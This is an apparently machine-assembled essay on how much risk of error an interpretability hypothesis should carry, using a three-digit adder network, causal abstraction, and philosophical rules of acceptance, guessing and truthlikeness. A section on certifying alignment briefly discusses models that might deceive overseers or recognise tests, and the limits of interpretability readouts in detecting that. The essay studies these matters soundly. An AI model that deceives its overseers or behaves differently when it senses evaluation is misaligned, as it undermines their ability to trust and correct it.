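# How bold an interpretability hypothesis should be before it is trusted

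## What makes an explanation of a neural network bold, broad or exact

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the numbers in these operations, so no programmer wrote the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. They produce interpretability hypotheses, which are claims about the network's internal steps. Developers may want to rely on such a claim when they decide whether a model is safe to release. They would learn more from a more detailed claim, but it could also be wrong in more ways.

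Suppose a network takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. One researcher concludes that on every input the network first adds x and y at a particular place inside it, and then adds z. When the researcher tests this account by changing the network's internal values, the account's predictions are right nine times in ten. A second researcher makes the same claim only for inputs where x is below 5 and y is below 2. That covers 100 of the 1,000 possible inputs, and there the predictions are right every time. For someone who wants to know what happens inside the network on an arbitrary input, the broad account gives an answer that is probably good, while the narrow account usually gives none. Someone who must avoid wrong answers may still prefer the narrow account. The choice depends partly on what "right nine times in ten" measures, which is not obvious.

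### Mechanistic explanations and causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers can already account for everything a network does in terms of its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the internal values the network produces on a given input). But people cannot follow such an account. A mechanistic explanation is meant to be much simpler and still accurate about how the network works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as an algorithm that people can understand and that explains the model's computation.

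*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which an explanation must concern the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, and trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output. It must also be falsifiable, which the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), takes to mean that it yields testable predictions.

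Writing down an algorithm that adds three digits is easier than defining what it means for a network to implement that algorithm rather than another with the same outputs. The usual definition is causal abstraction, a relation that holds when a simple causal model and the network agree under matching interventions. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention forces a variable to a chosen value.

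The core requirement in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), taken from earlier work by Rubenstein and colleagues, is that two procedures give the same result. In the first, the researcher intervenes on the detailed system, lets it run, and translates the outcome into the terms of the simple model. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention and carries it out in the simple model. The paper's example is a vote with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond in the same way to campaign advertisements. A model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner is a sound simplification as long as the interventions concern the advertisements. If someone forces one individual's vote, it becomes unclear which intervention in the simple model corresponds to it. A simple model also should not replace three variables with their sum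 if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

To test an explanation of a network, the researcher pairs each variable of the proposed algorithm with a group of the network's internal values and checks whether corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Under the strict definition, the algorithm either fits the network or does not. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would judge whether two pairs of shapes are both matching or both mismatched, then confirmed with code that the intended algorithm fits under every permitted intervention. In trained networks, the fit is typically partial.

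### One interchange intervention, step by step

The theory does not dictate which interventions to try. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input. The three-digit adder is their illustration. The hypothesis is that a certain location in the network, L1, holds x + y. One test goes as follows:

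1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the values that appear at L1.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite L1 with the recorded values and let the rest of the network carry on as usual.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The partial sum from the source is 4 + 5 = 9, the base still supplies z = 3, and so the prediction is 12.
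5. Score the test 1 if the network outputs 12, and 0 otherwise.

The swap is needed because a network can contain information it doesn't use. A probe, a small model trained to read some quantity off the network's internal values, may find x + y at a place that has no influence on the output. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which something like this happens. Overwriting the value shows whether the rest of the network depends on it.

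Passing one swap test is weak evidence, though. The table shows what the network would output after the swap if L1 held various other things and the network got whatever else it needed from elsewhere.

| What L1 holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| x alone, or y alone | 9 | 9 |
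| z alone | 9 | 12 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The test needs both sources because the first doesn't distinguish x + y from the other two partial sums, and the second doesn't distinguish it from z. Only the hypothesis under test predicts 12 for both.

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps whose result the explanation predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, still defines it this way, as the proportion of input pairs in a dataset on which the network and the algorithm agree. A dataset of 1,000 inputs gives a million ordered pairs. If every pair passes, and a corresponding check succeeds for the place that holds z, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network in the strict sense.

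Interchange accuracy depends on which pairs of inputs are tested. If every pair uses the same input as both base and source, the swap changes nothing. Interchange accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy on the task, as Geiger and colleagues note in the 2023 paper, so it doesn't measure anything about the inside of the network.

### Why a bolder claim is a less probable one

The content of a hypothesis, or its boldness, is how much it rules out. The broad account of the adder is bold because it would be false if any one of a million swaps came out differently than it predicts. Only 10,000 swaps could show the narrow account to be false, those in which base and source both come from its 100 inputs. The broad account entails the narrow one, but not the reverse.

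*Philosophy 5311* (2014), a course handout on Bayesian epistemology, states the law of probability that applies to such pairs: if P entails Q, then Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q). Q is true in every case where P is true, and perhaps in some others, so it is at least as probable as P. The philosopher of science Karl Popper illustrated this with the weather, in a passage quoted in the podcast episode *An Introduction to Popper's Theory of Content*. "Rain on Friday and fine on Saturday" is more informative than "rain on Friday", and less likely to be true. Evidence cannot reverse the order, because probabilities given the evidence obey the same law.

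If we followed only this law, we would claim nothing. "Either the network adds x and y first or it does not" is certain to be true but useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes an ordering of true theories, from Popper's work, in which logical truths are the most probable and the furthest from the whole truth. A similar case in interpretability comes from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, in which Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers. In one of their candidate explanations, which they call the trivial model, the network produces the whole sum in one step. This explanation fits perfectly at every layer because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. Learning more than this requires accepting some risk of error, and philosophers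 since Popper have proposed rules for how much to accept.

The law ranks two claims only when one entails the other. If the second researcher had concluded that the network adds y and z first on those 100 inputs, the two accounts would conflict, and we could tell which was more probable only from evidence. Popper held more generally that theories with more content are less probable. But he also measured a theory's content by its improbability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains, so the general version is partly true by definition.

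### Content, coverage, tests passed and probability of truth

It is easy to slide from one merit of an explanation to another. For the adder they come apart like this, assuming that the researchers have run every possible swap:

| | Broad account | Narrow account | Trivial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | most | less | none about internal steps |
| Share of inputs covered | 100% | 10% | 0% |
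| Share of tests passed | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability that all of it is true | 0 | as near 1 as testing can bring it | 1 |

Coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call strength, is only one part of content. Suppose a third researcher adds to the broad account that L1 stores the partial sum as separate tens and units. The new account covers the same 1,000 inputs but rules out more possibilities.

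The account gets a zero in the bottom row despite passing 90% of its tests because it claims that, on every input, L1 holds x + y and the network uses it. One failed swap, properly carried out, refutes that claim, and here 100,000 failed. In Popper's scheme, a false prediction means that a theory "cannot be completely correct", while true predictions corroborate a theory but never verify it. Strictly, the failures refute only the combination of the algorithm and the chosen location. The network might still add x and y first somewhere else, so the 2021 paper treats each pairing of variables with locations as a separate hypothesis and searches over many of them.

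The 90% does support a weaker, statistical claim. If a researcher drew 1,000 of the million pairs at random and 900 passed, they could reasonably conclude that the account predicts between 88% and 92% of all swaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly define approximate abstraction as agreement above a chosen cutoff. Such a claim can be very probable, but it doesn't specify which swaps fail.

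This omission can matter a great deal. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis that passes 70% of its tests is mostly successful, or whether the algorithm might be "a completely misleading explanation". The score alone cannot answer that question. Suppose the adder handles 51 inputs by a different procedure, so that any swap between one of them and another input fails. Those 51 inputs would produce about 99,000 failures, nearly all of the failures behind the broad account's 90% score. The account would then be perfect on the other 949 inputs and worthless on these 51. Small lapses scattered over all 1,000 inputs could produce the same score, but the account would then be a decent approximation everywhere. Some earlier work avoided this difficulty by looking for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm fits perfectly, which yields narrow, exact explanations. Pîslar and colleagues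 consider that standard too rigid because a single failed swap counts as total failure.

A perfect score does not guarantee that an explanation is true either. Trained networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, so researchers have to learn a mapping that picks it out, and they usually restrict themselves to simple linear mappings such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some mapping matches the two. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, for the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. These models had learned nothing and could not do the task, so the structure the tests detected came from the mapping. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation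 when the researcher had more freedom in choosing the mapping.

### Certifying that a model is aligned

Roughly, a model is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend and has no harmful aims of its own. Certifying it as aligned means accepting that claim firmly enough to act on it, for instance by releasing the model, but does not require certainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less sure. Anthropic still released the models, but limited access to Mythos to vetted users.

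Many of the claims a developer has to accept in such a decision are that something is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Such claims are bold in the sense used here, even though they sound modest. For example, the claim that no part of a network works towards deceiving its overseers on any input entails the same claim about each part and each class of inputs, so it cannot be more probable than any of those narrower claims.

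Neither account of the adder would help much with a claim like that. The narrow one leaves 900 inputs unexamined. The broad one covers every input, but it gets enough of them wrong that 51 inputs handled by a separate procedure could be among its errors.

Tools that look directly for harmful states have a related problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes scores from 1 to 10 for internal states such as treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", which are what interpretability tools extracted from the model. That score is evidence that the model lacks the state only to the extent that the tools would have detected it if it were there.

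## Rules that trade probability against content, from Popper and Levi to theories of guessing

Philosophers proposed rules for how much risk of error to accept with scientific theories and everyday guesses in mind. But most of these rules need only a list of rival hypotheses and a probability for each, and an interpretability researcher can at least estimate those probabilities.

### Popper and Carnap on support

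Popper thought scientists should look for bold, improbable theories, because they can test such theories more severely, and surviving a severe test counts for more. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), measured the support for a hypothesis by its probability given the evidence. This probability is closer to what people want to know when they have to rely on a claim.

Huber (2007), in *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, shows the conflict by asking which other hypotheses are confirmed when one is. In the test on the three-digit adder, the network outputs 12, as it should if the location L1 holds x + y. On the view that Huber associates with Popper, evidence confirms a hypothesis that entails it, given background knowledge. The output then confirms that L1 holds x + y, and also the bolder claim that L1 holds x + y as separate tens and units, because that claim entails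 the same output. On Carnap's view, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis's probability given the evidence exceeds a threshold of at least one half. If a hypothesis passes the threshold, so does every weaker claim it entails, such as "L1 holds some partial sum".

Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that the two views cannot simply be merged. Suppose evidence E confirms whatever it entails, and that when it confirms a claim, it also confirms every stronger claim. For any hypothesis H, E entails "E or H" and therefore confirms it. H is stronger than "E or H", so E confirms H too. The result of a single test on a network would then confirm every hypothesis about anything. Hempel gave up the principle about stronger claims, and with it the idea that confirmation rewards content.

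### Hempel's epistemic utility and Levi's rule

In 1960 Hempel reintroduced content by treating acceptance as a decision under uncertainty. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis gains something if it is true and loses something if it is false. Hempel called these gains and losses epistemic utilities and wanted to measure them "from the point of view of pure scientific research" (quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)*), leaving out practical advantages.

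Hempel proposed that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis gains the content it adds to the evidence if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the hypothesis has probability p, the expected gain is that content times (2p − 1), which is positive whenever the hypothesis is more likely true than false. As Huber observes, the rule therefore leads back to judging hypotheses by their probability. If five rival mechanisms are equally likely and one of them must be true, each has an 80% chance of being false, so a scientist who applies the rule to one mechanism at a time would reject all five while knowing that one is true.

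Isaac Levi avoided this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) by comparing all the possible answers to a question at once. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the procedure:

1. The inquirer lists answers of which exactly one must be true. Levi calls the list the ultimate partition, and its members are its cells.
2. The inquirer may accept any single cell or any disjunction of cells, such as "red or white". Accepting the disjunction of all the cells amounts to suspending judgement.
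3. Each cell has a probability Q on the evidence and a second number M, which fixes content. The M values add up to 1. An answer's content is 1 minus the total M of the cells it leaves open.
4. The inquirer accepts the answer with the highest weighted average of probability and content, αQ + (1 − α)(1 − M).

Dividing this average by α and subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking, and leaves a simpler expression:

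expected utility = Q − qM, where q = (1 − α)/α.

Both Q and M add up over cells, so each cell contributes its own Q − qM to the total. The inquirer can therefore judge each cell separately, rejecting those whose Q is below q times their M and accepting that the truth lies among the rest. With five equally likely mechanisms and equal M, each mechanism has a Q of 0.2 and a rejection threshold of 0.2q, so the inquirer rejects none of them as long as q is at most 1.

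The number q measures how much risk of error the inquirer will accept for the sake of content. At q = 0 the inquirer never goes beyond what is already certain. Levi lets the inquirer choose any value between 0 and 1, but no higher, because above 1 the inquirer would prefer accepting a contradiction to suspending judgement. Accepting a contradiction has utility 0, because its probability and its M are both 0, while suspending judgement has utility 1 − q, which is negative when q is above 1.

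In an earlier version of the theory, which Hempel and Levi reached independently, the inquirer could only accept a single cell or suspend judgement completely. Levi later argued that anyone who excludes partial doubt must justify this. Olsson agrees that an inquirer who asks what colour a liquid will turn may accept "red or white", but denies that this answers the question, since the inquirer would go on looking. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has narrowed four mechanisms down to two may accept that result but has not yet answered the question.

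Acceptance is a serious step for Levi. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, explains that the inquirer treats accepted claims as certain, both in further research and in practical decisions, until there is good reason to reopen them. A rejected cell is no longer a serious possibility. Of the rules discussed here, Levi's therefore comes closest to certifying a claim about a model. But the utility contains only probability and content, so the harm that an error would do has no influence on it. (Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1950s over whether such harm should affect what scientists accept.)

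### Four mechanisms, then seven

Suppose a researcher is sure that the adder works in one of four ways, and that tests so far have led to these probabilities:

- A: it adds x and y first (0.5)
- B: it adds y and z first (0.3)
- C: it adds x and z first (0.15)
- D: it forms no partial sum at all (0.05)

If the cells have equal M, each has M = 0.25 and the threshold is q/4.

| q | Threshold | Accepted conclusion | Its probability |
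|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | A or B | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | A, B or C | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | A, B, C or D | 1 |

At q = 1, "A or B" has utility 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.25 for A alone and 0.2 for "A, B or C". The researcher could accept A alone only if the threshold rose above B's probability of 0.3, which requires q above 1.2. A researcher who accepts "A or B" drops C and D from later calculations, even though there was a 20% chance that one of them was right.

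Now suppose that a colleague with the same evidence also wants to know how the network stores x + y, and splits A into four cells, one for each of four possible formats. Each of these cells has a probability of 0.125. The colleague gives all seven cells an equal M of 1/7, so the threshold at q = 1 is now about 0.143. The colleague therefore rejects D and every variant of A, and accepts "B or C". That conclusion has a probability of 0.45, while A, which the colleague has rejected, has a total probability of 0.5.

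Four is the smallest number of variants that has this effect here, but the problem is general. If A has probability P and is split into n equally probable variants, the colleague rejects them all when P/n is below q/(n + 3). As n grows, this condition approaches P < q. With equal M for every cell, an inquirer can therefore reject any mechanism less probable than q by splitting it into enough variants. Splitting one hypothesis can also prevent the rejection of another. At q = 0.5 the researcher rejected D, but if A had seven variants, the threshold would fall to 0.05 and D would not be rejected.

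The colleague can avoid the odd result by keeping A's total M at 1/4 and dividing it equally among the variants. Each variant then has M = 1/16, so its threshold at q = 1 is 0.0625, well below its probability. B, C and D keep their old thresholds, so the conclusion is "A or B" again. If the variants were unequally likely, the colleague might reject some of them, but never all. If every variant's probability were below q times its M, A's probability would be below q times its total M, which it is not.

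So the verdict on A depends on its total M, which is 1/4 for someone who starts by asking which digits the network adds first and 4/7 for someone who starts from the list of seven and treats its cells alike. Neither the evidence nor the formula favours one starting point. In Levi's theory, inquirers choose the partition to reflect what they want to find out. This is reasonable, but it means that two researchers with the same data and the same q can disagree about whether to reject the most likely mechanism. Interpretability researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the partition, because they can nearly always describe a mechanism in more detail.

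One way to limit the freedom is to set M equal to each cell's probability before the evidence. Mapping Ignorance writes Levi's formula this way, and Huber reports that by 2003 Levi had come to favour the corresponding measure of content. At q = 1, the inquirer then rejects exactly those cells that the evidence has made less probable. The partition still affects the result if the inquirer spreads the initial probabilities evenly over it, but the effect is less perverse. Suppose the first researcher began with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four mechanisms, the colleague began with 1/7 for each of the seven cells, and both then saw the same test results. The colleague would end up with 0.8 for A and 0.12 for B and accept A alone, whereas the researcher accepts "A or B".

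### Huber's conditions and his convergence theorem

Levi left q open. Huber is also permissive about the formula, but tries to show that every formula of a certain kind leads to the right place in the end. Each of these formulas combines two measures. Plausibility is the hypothesis's probability given the evidence. Informativeness rises as the hypothesis gets logically stronger. It may be the hypothesis's initial probability of being false, or the probability that it is false supposing that the evidence is false, or a mixture of the two. The formula must meet two conditions:

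- **Continuity.** If one hypothesis is more informative than another by any given amount, it also gets the higher score, provided that its shortfall in plausibility is small enough.
- **Demarcation.** A contradiction, which is as informative and as implausible as possible, gets the same score as a logical truth, which is the reverse. Call this score β.

The simplest example is plausibility plus informativeness minus 1. If informativeness is the initial probability that the hypothesis is false, this score equals the hypothesis's probability given the evidence minus its initial probability. This is Levi's utility with q = 1 and M set to the initial probabilities. With a lower q, Levi's utility violates Demarcation, because suspending judgement then scores higher than accepting a contradiction.

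Huber justifies these formulas with a theorem about what happens as evidence accumulates. It has four conditions:

1. The hypotheses and the evidence are statements in a formal language for arithmetic with finitely many additional predicates and function symbols.
2. The evidence is an endless series of true statements that separates the possible worlds. For any two worlds, the series settles some statement that is true in one and false in the other.
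3. The assessor gives probability 0 to nothing except contradictions.
4. The formula satisfies Demarcation and a weaker form of Continuity, which concerns hypotheses whose probabilities approach 1 or approach 0.

If one hypothesis is true and another false, and neither is logically true or contradictory, then after finitely many pieces of evidence the true one's score stays above β and the false one's stays below it. If two such hypotheses are both true or both false, and one entails the other, the stronger one eventually scores higher and continues to do so. These results hold in every possible world except for a set to which the assessor assigns probability zero.

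The proof relies on an earlier result by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which shows that the probability of each hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, again with exceptions of probability zero. Once two true hypotheses both have probabilities close to 1, they hardly differ in plausibility, and Continuity ensures that the more informative one is preferred.

This gives content a role that it lacked in Carnap's measure, and the assessor ends up preferring the most informative truths. But the theorem is of limited help to someone who must decide about a network this month, because the assessor cannot tell when the scores have settled. Huber calls the restriction to almost all worlds and to separating evidence a serious flaw, though one that a different framework could avoid. Separation is a demanding condition for tests on networks. For example, someone who only repeated the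 swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would never separate x + y from the other two partial sums. Levi would not have defended his own rule in this way, because according to Rott's *The Value of Truth and the Value of Information* (2010), he rejected the idea that convergence to the truth is the ultimate aim of inquiry.

Huber wants refuted theories to differ in value, since physics has made progress even though nearly every interesting theory in it has turned out false. But the result about false hypotheses also lets anyone raise a refuted theory's value by adding an unrelated claim to it. Mapping Ignorance raises this problem for the version of Levi's formula with initial probabilities, using the example of Newtonian mechanics joined to the stories of the Greek gods. Once the evidence has refuted Newtonian mechanics, adding the stories increases content without lowering probability, so the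 combination scores higher than Newtonian mechanics alone. The broad account of the adder, which fails a tenth of its tests, is refuted in the same sense, so researchers using such a formula could raise its score by adding guesses about another part of the network. Some philosophers respond by measuring truthlikeness, or how close a false theory comes to the truth.

Huber's theory, in *The Plausibility-Informativeness Theory*, identifies candidate hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if it is at least as plausible and at least as informative as its negation, and better in one of the two respects. Huber does not use "accept" to mean "hold to be true", and the theory does not settle when someone should adopt a hypothesis, apart from easy cases such as one that is known to be true and answers the question. In the example with four mechanisms, assuming equal initial probabilities and the first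 measure of informativeness, four conclusions qualify: A, "A or B", "A or C" and "A or D". A researcher would still have to choose one of them, a measure of informativeness, and a way of combining informativeness with plausibility.

### Dorst and Mandelkern on good guesses

People routinely trade probability against content when they guess. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, imagine Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. Based on earlier applicants' choices, he will pick Yale with probability 38%, Harvard with 30%, Stanford with 20% and NYU with 12%. If someone asks where he will go, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it is more likely to be true than "Yale". "Yale or Stanford" is also strange, because it includes Stanford but leaves out Harvard, which is more probable.

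To explain this pattern, Dorst and Mandelkern suppose that a false guess is worth nothing and that a true guess is worth more the more it rules out. Let P be the guess's probability, R the share of complete answers that it rules out, and J a number of at least 1 for how much the guesser values being informative. A good guess maximises

P × J^R.

"Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so R = 3/4. "Yale or Harvard" has R = 1/2, and naming all four schools has R = 0. With J = 5, "Yale" scores about 1.27, "Yale or Harvard" 1.52, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" 1.32, and all four 1. Other values of J lead to other guesses:

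| J | Best guess | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.67 | any of the four schools | 100% |
| 1.67 to 2.80 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% |
| 2.80 to 10.25 | Yale or Harvard | 68% |
| above 10.25 | Yale | 38% |

"Yale or Stanford" is never the best guess, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out just as much and is more probable. "Not Yale" is worse than "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" for the same reason.

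The formula is close to Levi's, as Dorst and Mandelkern acknowledge, but they object to how Levi's utility ranks answers that are not the best. Asked whether Latif will go to Yale, someone using Levi's utility with q above 0.76 would give "yes" a negative score, ranking it below the contradiction "he will and he won't", which scores 0. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives every answer with some chance of being true a score above 0. Their guesser can also be bolder than Levi's inquirer. With the four mechanisms, anyone whose J is above about 6.55 guesses A alone, which Levi's rule does not allow at any permitted value of q when M is equal.

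They do not offer a way to calculate the right J. They regard it as a feature of a person's state of mind, like a preference or an attitude to risk, and think it changes easily from one question to the next. They suggest that people tend towards a J that makes their guess stand out from the alternatives, though they need not. If Yale and Harvard were at 40% each and the other two at 10% each, "Yale or Harvard" would be far ahead of its rivals for some values of J, while "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" could never do better than tie with "Yale, Harvard or NYU". Practical stakes do not set J directly. If someone threatens to punch you for a wrong answer, you may sensibly keep quiet, but your best guess can stay the same.

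The theory covers belief only in a weak sense. Dorst and Mandelkern are sympathetic to Ben Holguín's proposal that people believe whatever follows from their best guess. On this view, someone can believe that Latif will go to Yale while giving it a probability of 38%. They accept that being sure is a different state with a different role. An engineer could believe in this weak sense that a network uses mechanism A without being justified in releasing the network on that basis.

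### Skipper's objection and his replacement

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the general idea but objects to R, the share of answers that a guess rules out. For a fair coin, a guesser with J = 4 is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails", since both score 1. For a fair die, the same guesser does best by naming exactly four of the six faces, which scores about 1.06, while a single face scores 0.53. Skipper finds this odd because in both cases the guesser has no reason to favor any outcome, so a risk-neutral guesser should find all guesses equally good, just as they would be indifferent between bets at fair odds.

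Another objection, from Skipper, is that the ranking of two guesses should not depend on how finely we divide the options outside both, but here it can. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson 1%, and everyone else together 1%. If everyone else counts as one option, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" for any J above 1.03. If we instead list many other players separately, both guesses rule out almost the whole field, so R hardly differs between them. At J = 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 157 other players. A long enough list has this effect however much the guesser values content.

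His replacement measures how specific a guess is by the logarithm of n/c, where n is the number of cells and c is the number that the guess leaves open. A good guess then maximises

P × J^log(n/c).

With natural logarithms this equals P × (n/c)^k, where k is the logarithm of J. The factor n^k is the same for every guess about a given question, so guesses rank by P/c^k, and the length of the list no longer affects the ranking. When J is e, about 2.72, k is 1 and every guess about a fair coin or die scores the same. Skipper calls this the point of neutrality. It gives J a fixed reference point, which Dorst and Mandelkern's formula lacks, but guessers may still choose any J above or below it.

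Dorst and Mandelkern think that a guesser may always choose how many cells to include, and their formula guarantees that some J makes each number best. Skipper's new formula does not always do this. In a race where three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best guess under Skipper's formula is the whole field if J is below about 1.73, the top two if J is between about 1.73 and 1.97, and the favourite alone if J is higher. But if the chances are 50%, 26% and 24%, no J makes the top two the best guess. For that to happen with the favourite at 50%, the second horse would need a chance of about 27.4%. Skipper admits that this cut-off may look arbitrary, but replies that it follows from a formula with independent support.

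The two sides also disagree about the golf case. Dorst and Mandelkern think it natural that the leading options stand out more when the rest of the probability is spread over many others, and people may well guess that way. But Skipper's condition seems better for deciding what to accept about a network, because the number of unlikely alternatives on a researcher's list is often an accident.

But Skipper's condition covers only cells outside the two guesses, so it doesn't help when someone subdivides the favoured hypothesis. The table applies the rules to the adder's four mechanisms, and then to the seven cells we get from splitting A into four equally likely variants.

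| Rule | Four cells | Seven cells |
|---|---|---|
| Levi, q = 1, equal M | A or B | B or C |
| Levi, q = 1, A's total M kept at 1/4 | A or B | A or B |
| Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 10 | A | B or C |
| Skipper, J = 2 | A | B |

Both theories of guessing measure specificity by counting cells, so both treat a variant of A as no more specific than the whole of B. Dorst and Mandelkern intend this result. They hold that a guess is good or bad only relative to a question, and the longer list poses a different question. But the developer who reads a researcher's conclusion may not know which question the researcher had in mind, and "the network uses B" would mislead the developer if they took it to mean that B is the most likely of the four mechanisms.

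An older use of guessing avoids the difficulty by ignoring content. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) considers forced choices between two propositions in which the guesser's only aim is to pick a true one. Someone choosing between A and B picks A, because its probability is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, and the number of variants of A makes no difference. Horowitz needs neither J nor a partition, and uses such guesses to explain what it means for degrees of belief to be accurate. But a researcher writing up a finding about a network has to decide how much to claim, which is already settled in a forced choice.

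## Scoring explanations that are known to be partly false

Most explanations of trained networks fail some of their tests, so researchers usually know that they are strictly false. The rules for weighing probability against content cannot rank such explanations sensibly. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula multiplies by probability, so it gives every refuted account a score of zero. Levi's gives a refuted account a score of −qM, which is higher the more the account claims. Neither score helps a researcher decide whether an account of the adder that predicts 90% of swaps is better than one that predicts 60%.

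Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about some matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the number of planets, which is eight. "There are nine planets" is false, but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". It is arguably also closer than some true statements, such as "the number of planets is not nine". A measure of truthlikeness has to reward both how much a theory says and how much of it is right. Cevolani (2011) points out in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information* that if only truth mattered, an empty truth would be as good as a complete one. A contradiction would score highest if only content mattered.

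### Popper's definition and the Miller-Tichý proof

In 1963, Popper proposed a definition of what makes one theory closer to the truth than another. He divided everything that follows from a theory into true consequences and false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences plus other true ones, and no false consequences that B lacks. A is also closer if it drops some of B's false consequences, adds no new false ones, and keeps all of B's true ones.

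In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Suppose that in the adder L1 holds x + y, but a second location, L2, does not hold z. On one account, L1 holds x + y and L2 holds z. A rival account includes only the false claim about L2. The first account seems closer to the truth, because it has the same mistake and gets one more thing right. But it also entails the conjunction of the two claims, which is false and which the rival does not entail, so the definition does not rank it above the rival.

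The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general proof, which covers both ways A could be closer to the truth than B. In the proof, A and B are both false, and f is a false consequence of A.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks. Then A also entails "a and f", which is false. B does not entail this, because it would then entail a. So A's extra truth brings an extra falsehood.
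2. Suppose B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. B then also entails "if f then g", which logicians count as true because f is false. A does not entail this, because together with f it would give g. So A avoids one of B's falsehoods only by missing one of B's truths.

Miller (1977), in *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*, therefore called Popper's theory of closeness to the truth vacuous. Popper was tempted to compare theories by their true consequences alone, but then a stronger false theory always counts as closer to the truth than a weaker false theory it entails. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", and adding the stories of the Greek gods to Newtonian mechanics would bring it closer to the truth too.

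### Content, consequence and likeness approaches

Philosophers have since tried to repair the idea in three ways. One is the content approach, which keeps Popper's two factors, a theory's truth value and its strength, and measures them differently. But "there are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false and about equally strong, so a measure based only on these factors can't distinguish them.

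Consequence approaches still count true and false consequences, but only relevant ones. In the adder example, the separate claims about L1 and L2 would count, but not their conjunction. It is hard to define which consequences are relevant. If only the simplest statements count, then "L1 holds x + y or L2 holds z" has no relevant consequences, even though it is informative.

Likeness approaches start from distances between possible situations. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" makes two, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. Counting mistakes works well for complete descriptions, but a claim such as "it is hot" leaves several situations open, and philosophers disagree about how to combine their distances. Tichý and Graham Oddie took the average. On that measure, "hot or dry" is further from the truth than "hot or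 dry or windy" (1.5 mistakes against about 1.43), even though both are true and the first says more. Ilkka Niiniluoto preferred to combine the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances. With equal weights, his measure puts "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", even though it adds only the false claim that the weather is still.

Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, doubts that any general formula can fit most of our judgements about which wrong guess is better, even for simple numbers. If the able-bodied people in a house have 90 legs between them, 94 seems a better guess than 91, because 91 is impossible. If someone received 8 dollars, 4 and 16 may seem equally bad guesses because each is wrong by a factor of two, but 16 is twice as far from 8.

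### Counting right and wrong claims

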